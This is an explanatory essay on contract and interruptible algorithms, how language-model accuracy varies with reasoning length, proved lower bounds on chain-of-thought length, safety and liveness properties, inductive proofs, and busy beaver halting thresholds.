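We can stop an *interruptible* algorithm whenever we like, but we have to tell a *contract* algorithm in advance how long it will have. A contract version of the route planner might divide the map into squares and choose the smallest squares it can handle in the time. If we allow it eight seconds and stop it after seven, it may have no route. According to *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002), contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones.

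We can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with larger budgets and keeping the answer from the longest finished run. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After the first run finishes, the longest finished run is always at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time.

To see why, note that the run with budget 2^k ends at time:

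1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

The next run ends at 2^(k+2) − 1, and until then the longest finished run has length 2^k. So if we interrupt the program at a time t between these two:

t ≤ 2^(k+2) − 1 < 4 × 2^k

Dividing by 4 gives 2^k > t/4. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends. Just before second 15, for example, the 1-, 2- and 4-second runs have finished but the 8-second run has not, so the best answer comes from the 4-second run.

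Doubling the budget each time gives the lowest worst-case factor. If each budget is a times the one before, the factor is a²/(a − 1), as Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) report in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*. This is 4 for a = 2 and 4.5 for both a = 1.5 and a = 3. Zilberstein et al. proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of budgets has a factor below 4. Applying Bernstein and colleagues' proof for several processors to a single processor gives a short argument for this bound.

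Let H_k be the total length of the first k runs, and let R be the worst-case factor. Just before run k + 1 ends, the time is H_(k+1), and the longest finished run has length H_k − H_(k−1). So:

H_(k+1) ≤ R × (H_k − H_(k−1))

Write p_k for the ratio H_(k+1)/H_k. Dividing both sides by H_k gives:

p_k ≤ R × (1 − 1/p_(k−1))

For any p of at least 1, 4 × (1 − 1/p) is at most p, because (p − 2)² is never negative. If R were less than 4, each ratio would therefore be smaller than the last. But the ratios can't fall below 1, so they would approach some limit d. This limit would satisfy d ≤ R × (1 − 1/d), which is impossible because the right-hand side is less than d. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that under mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve a factor of four.

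More processors or more information can reduce the factor. Bernstein and colleagues' formula gives about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten. Angelopoulos and Kamali consider a predicted deadline. If we expect to need an answer at 100 seconds, we can scale the budgets so that a 50-second run ends exactly then, which reduces the factor to two. But if the deadline comes at 99 seconds, the longest finished run lasts only 25 seconds. To allow for an error of 10 seconds, we can instead schedule a 45-second run to end at 90 seconds, which gives a factor of about 2.2 if the prediction is right.

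These guarantees concern the length of the finished run, not the quality of its answer. If the contract planner has the profile in the table, a doubling schedule interrupted after four seconds has an average score of 70 instead of 88, because its longest finished run lasted two seconds. Bernstein and colleagues also assume that a longer run never gives a worse answer. A route planner could make up for a bad long run by keeping the shortest route it has found, but a question-answering program often cannot tell which of its answers is right.

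### Language models and reasoning tokens

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write out intermediate text, their *chain of thought*, before they answer. The number of tokens in this text is a convenient measure of the time they take.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, a prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, then gives one to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. They wrote 2,500 such questions, and another 2,500 that use code as the distraction.

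The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The *controlled* setup requested a certain amount of reasoning, either as a number of tokens or as a low, medium or high setting. In the *natural* setup, each model answered every question five times without a budget. The five answers were then ranked by length, and accuracy was compared across the shortest answers, the second shortest and so on.

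With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to around 85–90% with more. In the natural setup with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distraction was code, o3's accuracy rose with its reasoning budget, while Claude Opus 4's fell to about 80%.

In another task, models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best guide, but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students' actual grades in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard sets of arithmetic questions, Gema and colleagues found no such decline.

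The natural setup provides weak evidence that additional tokens cause errors. Ranking answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but a model that makes an early mistake may write more to try to recover. On the logic puzzles that Gema and colleagues also tested, the longest answers contained a lot of second-guessing, which fits this explanation. The decline on these puzzles was also more consistent in the natural setup than in the controlled one. The controlled setup provides better evidence, although the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

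Both setups compare separate runs of different lengths, so they give the kind of profile we would measure for a contract algorithm. To find out what a model has worked out after 1,000 tokens of a longer run, we have to stop it there and make it answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, did something similar with openly available models on the mathematics problem sets MATH-500 and AIME. When they kept only the beginning of a chain of thought, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. When they erased the whole chain, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

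Training can change how accuracy varies with the length of reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning made their accuracy collapse before they were trained with rewards for good reasoning. Afterwards, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overlong reasoning moved the peak to about 35–40 tokens and raised it slightly, to 77.1%.

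### Proved limits on short reasoning

Some tasks provably need many reasoning tokens, at least in idealised versions of the *transformer*, the design behind most language models. A transformer produces each token by passing its text through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A transformer can therefore carry out a longer series of dependent calculations than its layers allow only by writing down tokens and reading them back in.

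In one problem, a model is given five cups in a row and a list of n rearrangements to carry out in order, and must work out where each cup ends up. It can do this by writing down the arrangement after each move, much as the chain prover adds one sentence per step. He and colleagues study a version with 60 possible arrangements, in which guessing is right one time in 60. For long enough lists, no transformer that makes a fixed number of passes does noticeably better than guessing. This result depends on the conjecture that circuits of fixed depth (the class TC⁰) can't solve every problem in the class NC¹, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same conjecture to show that a fixed number of reasoning steps isn't enough for a task of following a chain of links.

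He and colleagues also trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that learned to write down every arrangement solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that wrote no intermediate steps solved only short lists, although those with more layers solved longer ones.

Other proofs show how the number of tokens must grow. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, study *parity*, the question of whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A transformer gathers information through *attention heads*, and in their idealised version each head reads from just one position at a time. They prove that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to N:

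1. We can fix some of the bits so that each result the transformer computes depends on only a limited number of the others.
2. If the chain is much shorter than N, we can fix all the bits that affect it and still leave some free.
3. The whole chain, including the answer, is then the same whatever the free bits are.
4. But changing any one bit changes the parity, so the answer must sometimes be wrong.

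Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, instead let only a summary of a few bits and a few individual tokens pass from the first part of the text to the rest while the model produces each token. They prove that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to input size for three tasks, including deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros and whether a network contains a path between two points. For each task, they construct two inputs with different right answers that the model cannot distinguish at any step of a short chain, so it must give the same answer to both. In their experiments, GPT-5.2's token use on the three tasks grew roughly linearly with input size, and its performance dropped substantially when its token budget was too small.

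The two idealised models give different results for parity. In Tomlinson and colleagues' version, a single token is enough, because one bit can record whether the first part of the string has an odd or even number of ones. A lower bound that holds for one idealisation may therefore not hold for a real model. Amiri and colleagues point out that ordinary transformers can in principle compute parity without a chain but have great difficulty learning to do so on long strings.

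These limits are also all asymptotic in the length of the input. Like O(n²) running times, they leave open a constant factor and the input length from which they apply. The proofs don't give either number for any particular model, so they don't establish how many tokens one needs for a 500-bit input. For any one length, a large enough network could store all the answers and need no chain of thought. Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and found that they still succeeded when the chain included only every third step, but not when it skipped many more.

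### What a profile assumes

The numbers in a measured profile come from a sample. If a model answers 450 out of 500 randomly chosen questions correctly, its accuracy on all questions of that kind is probably within about 2.6 percentage points of 90%. This margin accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, so it doesn't apply to other kinds of questions. Someone who had tested the models only on standard arithmetic would not have expected them to get worse at counting two pieces of fruit.

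The system also has to stay the same. The curves for Claude Opus 4 and o3 went in opposite directions on the questions with code, and the audio model's curve changed with further training, so we need to measure again when a developer replaces or retrains a model. If we measure time in seconds, the hardware has to stay the same too.

The profile ends at the longest run we measured, and extending it would require an assumption about how the curve continues. In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose with moderate reasoning, then fell, and recovered with the longest reasoning. Anyone who stopped measuring during the fall would have missed the recovery.

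## What the first n steps show about later ones

A record of a system's first n steps can refute some claims about its whole run, but not others. In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety* properties, which mean that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction exact in 1985:

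- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within some finite number of steps, after which no continuation can repair the violation.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

"The prover never adds a false sentence" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a particular step and nothing later can undo it. "The prover eventually adds P5" is a liveness property, because the prover could always add P5 at the next step. The delayed prover still lacks P5 after a million steps, but adds it later.

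Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program gives exactly one answer" combines "it gives at most one answer" (safety) with "it gives at least one answer" (liveness).

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the claim is that the prover adds P5 by step 500, then 500 steps without P5 refute it for good. The table shows what a finite record can establish about four claims.

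| Claim | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prover adds P5 eventually | No | Yes |
| The prover adds P5 by step 500 | Yes | Yes |
| The prover never adds a false sentence | Yes | No |
| From some step onwards, the prover always has P5 | No | No |

The deadline has to be a specific number. Saying that the prover meets some deadline means only that it eventually adds P5, and no finite run can refute that.

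The table assumes that we have only the record. If we also know the update rule, we can often prove a claim about every later step.

### From checked steps to all steps

A property is *inductive* if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. An inductive property therefore holds at every step, which makes it an *invariant*. OCamlPro's *Induction*, part of a tutorial for the checking tool Mikino, uses the example of a stopwatch whose display starts at 0. At each step, the display returns to 0 if someone presses reset. Otherwise it goes up by 1 if the stopwatch is running and stays the same if it is paused.

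"The display is never negative" is inductive. It holds at the start, and if the display isn't negative now, none of the three possible next values is negative. Together, these two checks prove the property for every step. "The display is never above 4" holds at the start and for the first four steps, whichever buttons we press. But a running stopwatch that shows 4 will show 5 at the next step, so this property is not inductive. Mikino reports this failure, then runs the stopwatch from the start and finds an actual violation at step 5.

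A property can also be true without being inductive. Suppose a counter holds a whole number, starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step. It never shows 7, because it only shows even numbers. But "the counter doesn't show 7" is not inductive, because a counter that shows 5 has this property and loses it at the next step. The real counter never shows 5, but the single-step check doesn't use that fact.

We can fix the proof by *strengthening* the property to "the counter shows an even number". The new property is inductive, and it implies that the counter never shows 7. It is easier to prove because we can assume more about the current state.

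Another way is *k-induction*. We check the first k states, and then show that whenever k states in a row have the property, the next one has it too. With k = 2, the proof that the counter never shows 7 still fails, because the counter could go from 3 to 5 to 7. It also fails with k = 3, because the counter could go from 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. The proof works with k = 4, because no whole number leads to 1, so no four states in a row can lead to 7, and the first four states, 0, 2, 4 and 6, don't include 7.

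A program can try larger and larger values of k, whereas strengthening requires someone to think of "even". But k can get large, and proving that the counter never shows 1,001 takes k = 501. If the counter could also hold negative numbers, no k would be enough, because the sequence leading up to 7 would have no beginning. Strengthening the property with "even" works in all these cases.

A third way is to find a *completeness threshold*, a number of steps after which nothing new can happen. Suppose the stopwatch's display stops at 9. With ten possible displays, each either running or paused, it has 20 states. If a series of button presses can lead to a bad state, the shortest such series never repeats a state, so it has at most 19 steps, and we only need to check runs of that length. Ten steps are enough here, because the stopwatch can reach 9 in nine steps and pause there in one more. For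 a system with 64 bits of memory, the same argument gives a threshold of about 18 quintillion steps, which is usually too many to check.

### The busy beaver

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so we can't find a threshold by counting its possible situations, but we can still define one for halting. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó considered machines that start on a tape of zeros, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and have n states. A state is one row in the machine's table of instructions. For each symbol the machine might read, the row gives either an instruction to halt or the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state.

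There are only finitely many such n-state machines for each n, so one of those that halt must run the longest. S(n) is the number of steps it takes. If an n-state machine takes more than S(n) steps, it never halts. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because we could use such a program to solve the halting problem.

The first four busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Someone who watched it for a million steps would have seen about 2% of its run and could not have concluded that it never halts. Nobody knew at the time whether another five-state machine ran even longer before halting, so even 50 million steps without a halt did not prove that a machine would never halt.

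In 2024, an online group finished a proof that S(5) = 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof, which a computer can check using Coq, in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. A five-state machine that runs for more than 47,176,870 steps will never halt, and an ordinary computer can easily run that many steps.

To establish this threshold, the group first had to find out which of 181,385,789 machines halt. These represent all 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The ones that halt were easy to run. For almost all the others, the group looked for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting situation, and that the machine cannot leave in one step. If such a set exists, being in it is an inductive property, so the machine never halts.

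Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself forever only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many for any computer to simulate one at a time. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the whole proof into Lean in July 2026, so the result no longer depends on a single proof checker.

Thresholds can be much smaller on other kinds of machine. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* (Calude, Dinneen and Shu, 2002) studies programs of up to 84 bits on a register machine, which stores numbers in a few registers instead of on a tape. The paper proves that any of these programs still running after 100 instructions never halts.

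For six-state machines, we have only a lower bound on the threshold. Let 10↑↑k be a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*:

S(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8))

The bound is the value of the last of three towers of exponents. The first is a tower of eight tens, and the value of each tower is the height of the next. The machine behind this bound comes from an anonymous contributor called mxdys, who had broken the previous record nine days earlier, in June 2025, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. Nobody can run such a machine step by step, so researchers prove and apply rules that each cover an enormous number of steps.

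On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of undecided six-state machines had 608 entries, counting equivalent machines once. Each had run for at least 10 trillion steps without halting. Even rules that describe a machine exactly may not settle whether it halts. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system based on the language model Gemini that found such rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean. But it is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026).

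The best-known undecided machine, Antihydra, carries out a simple calculation with two numbers, a and b. They start at 8 and 0. In each round:

- If a is even, the machine replaces it with 3a/2 and adds 2 to b.
- If a is odd, the machine replaces it with (3a − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from b.

Antihydra halts if b ever falls below zero, which happens only if a has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even. In the first five rounds, a goes from 8 to 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, while b goes from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7. Halting looks very unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens, and we can't determine S(6) without settling the question.

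### When every instance has a proof but the general statement does not

For some machines, the usual axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, can't settle whether they ever halt. For example, we can build a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs for ever.

For any particular n, ZFC can then prove that the machine hasn't halted by step n, since writing out the first n steps is a proof. But the statement that the machine *never* halts is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't prove this if it is consistent. So:

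For every n, ZFC proves that the machine has not halted by step n, but it does not prove that the machine never halts.

The first line describes infinitely many proofs, one for each n. The second would need a single finite proof that covers every n.

ZFC can't prove a completeness threshold for this machine either. Suppose ZFC could prove that, for some number v, the machine never halts if it hasn't halted by step v. ZFC can also prove that the machine hasn't halted by step v, so it could prove that the machine never halts, which it can't. So if the machine has m states, ZFC can't prove the value of S(m), or even that S(m) is below some number we can write down, although S(m) is a definite number.

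If ZFC is consistent, we could add the axiom "the machine halts" to it without causing a contradiction. The new theory would prove that the machine halts at some step, but it would also prove, for each number n, that the machine hasn't halted by step n.

These machines have become much smaller. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit one, which had 7,910 states. The record fell to 432 states in August 2025 and improved four more times between 11 and 21 October 2026 (BusyBeaverWiki, *Logical independence*). Vladimir Reshetnikov found the smallest machine now known, which has 215 states, and a proof exists in Rocq (formerly Coq). One way to save states is to search for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. On a mathematics forum, theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked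 that the theory behind a 230-state machine from October 2026 appears to need only one axiom schema (a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms).

The proof for five-state machines uses only methods available in ZFC, so the smallest machine whose halting ZFC can't settle has between 6 and 215 states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC can't settle some 20-state machine. Adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC gives a stronger theory, which proves that the 215-state machine never halts, but there are other machines that this theory can't settle.

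Machines can also represent more ordinary mathematical questions. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test each even number in turn and halt if it finds a counterexample. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a version by Yedidia with 4,888 states, but Blanchard and colleagues cite one with 25. They also cite a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. No finite run of that machine could have proved the hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and had "full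 confidence" in it. If the proof is right, the 744-state machine never halts.

### Whether long silence is evidence

A long run without halting doesn't prove that a program will never halt, but it might make halting less likely. A program that never halts is certain to still be running after T steps, whereas one that does halt might have stopped by then. By Bayes' rule, each further step without a halt therefore can't lower the probability that the program runs for ever, but it is difficult to work out how much that probability rises.

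Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* starts with a toy machine that has eight three-bit programs. Two halt at step 1, one halts at each of steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. Suppose we pick a program at random and it is still running after step 5. Four of the six remaining programs will halt, so the chance that ours halts is 2/3. If it is still running after step 14, the chance is 1/2, and after step 16 it is zero. We could do the same for longer programs if we knew when the last of them halts, but no program can compute that time for every program length.

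Calude and Stay therefore assume a computable probability distribution over running times and treat all programs of the same length as equally likely. They prove that for any k we can then compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of ever halting. For one of their distributions, T only has to be k plus a constant that depends on the machine. If the constant were 3, T would be 23 for k = 20, so a program still running after 23 steps would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever halting.

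It is hard to believe that late halting is rare when a five-state machine can run for 47 million steps and then halt. The result follows from the assumed distribution over times, because the proof bounds the chance of halting after T by the total probability that this distribution gives to times from T onwards. Late halting is therefore rare if we assume that late times are rare.

We can see how much the assumption matters by comparing two priors. Both give a program a 1/2 chance of never halting. Let q be the chance that a program that does halt runs for more than T steps. If the program is still running after T steps, the chance that it will halt is:

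q / (1 + q)

The two priors can give very different chances of halting for the same program behaviour. Suppose the first sets q = 2^−T and the second sets q = 1/(1 + log₁₀ T), which makes very long runs much more common. After a million steps, the chance of halting is about 10^−301,030 under the first prior. Under the second, q is 1/7 and the chance of halting is 1/8. After 10 trillion steps, the chance under the second prior is still 1/15.

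Calude and Stay acknowledge that the choice of distribution is crucial, but they also defend their approach with a second argument that doesn't depend on the distribution. If a program of N bits halts at step t, we can describe t in little more than N bits, as "the step at which this program halts". But most large numbers have no such short description. So for most values of t larger than roughly 2^(2N), no N-bit program can halt at step t.

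I don't think this gives us the probability we want, because it only limits the chance that a program halts at a randomly chosen late step, and the program could halt at any late step. There are about a million 20-bit programs, so together they have at most about a million halting times. Even if every one eventually halted, almost all late steps would have no halts.

The probability also depends on the machine that runs the programs. As Calude and Stay point out, we could design a machine that tests the Riemann hypothesis when its program is the single bit 1. Because that program is so short, the threshold would be tiny. We could also make a machine count a huge number of steps for each useful one. They therefore recommend an "honest" machine, which counts neither too many steps nor too few. On theirs, the program for Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, and the threshold from their second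 argument is more than 10^2,097 steps. They agree that running a program for this long is hopeless.

Treating all programs as equally likely also makes sense only if we pick one at random. The 608 six-state machines on mxdys's list are there because no method has settled them yet, so they are far from a random sample.

For some of these machines, we can get better evidence from the way they work. Suppose that in Antihydra a is equally likely to be odd or even in each round, independently of earlier rounds. Then b rises by an average of 1/2 per round. Let p be the chance that b ever falls to one below its current value. Half the time this happens immediately. Otherwise b first rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so:

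p = 1/2 + p³/2

The relevant solution is p ≈ 0.618. The machine halts only if b falls to −1, and the chance of this from any given b is 0.618^(b+1). After ten rounds b is 11, so the chance is about 0.3%. If b reached 1,000, it would be about 10^−209. These figures depend on treating a as random, although the rule determines it completely.

BusyBeaverWiki describes Antihydra as "probviously" (a blend of "probably" and "obviously") non-halting. Similar arguments suggest that several other undecided machines, including one called Lucy's Moonlight, will halt, although they too have run for 10 trillion steps without halting. Another six-state machine is estimated to have a 3/5 chance of eventually repeating the same pattern for ever as it moves along the tape, and a 2/5 chance of halting.
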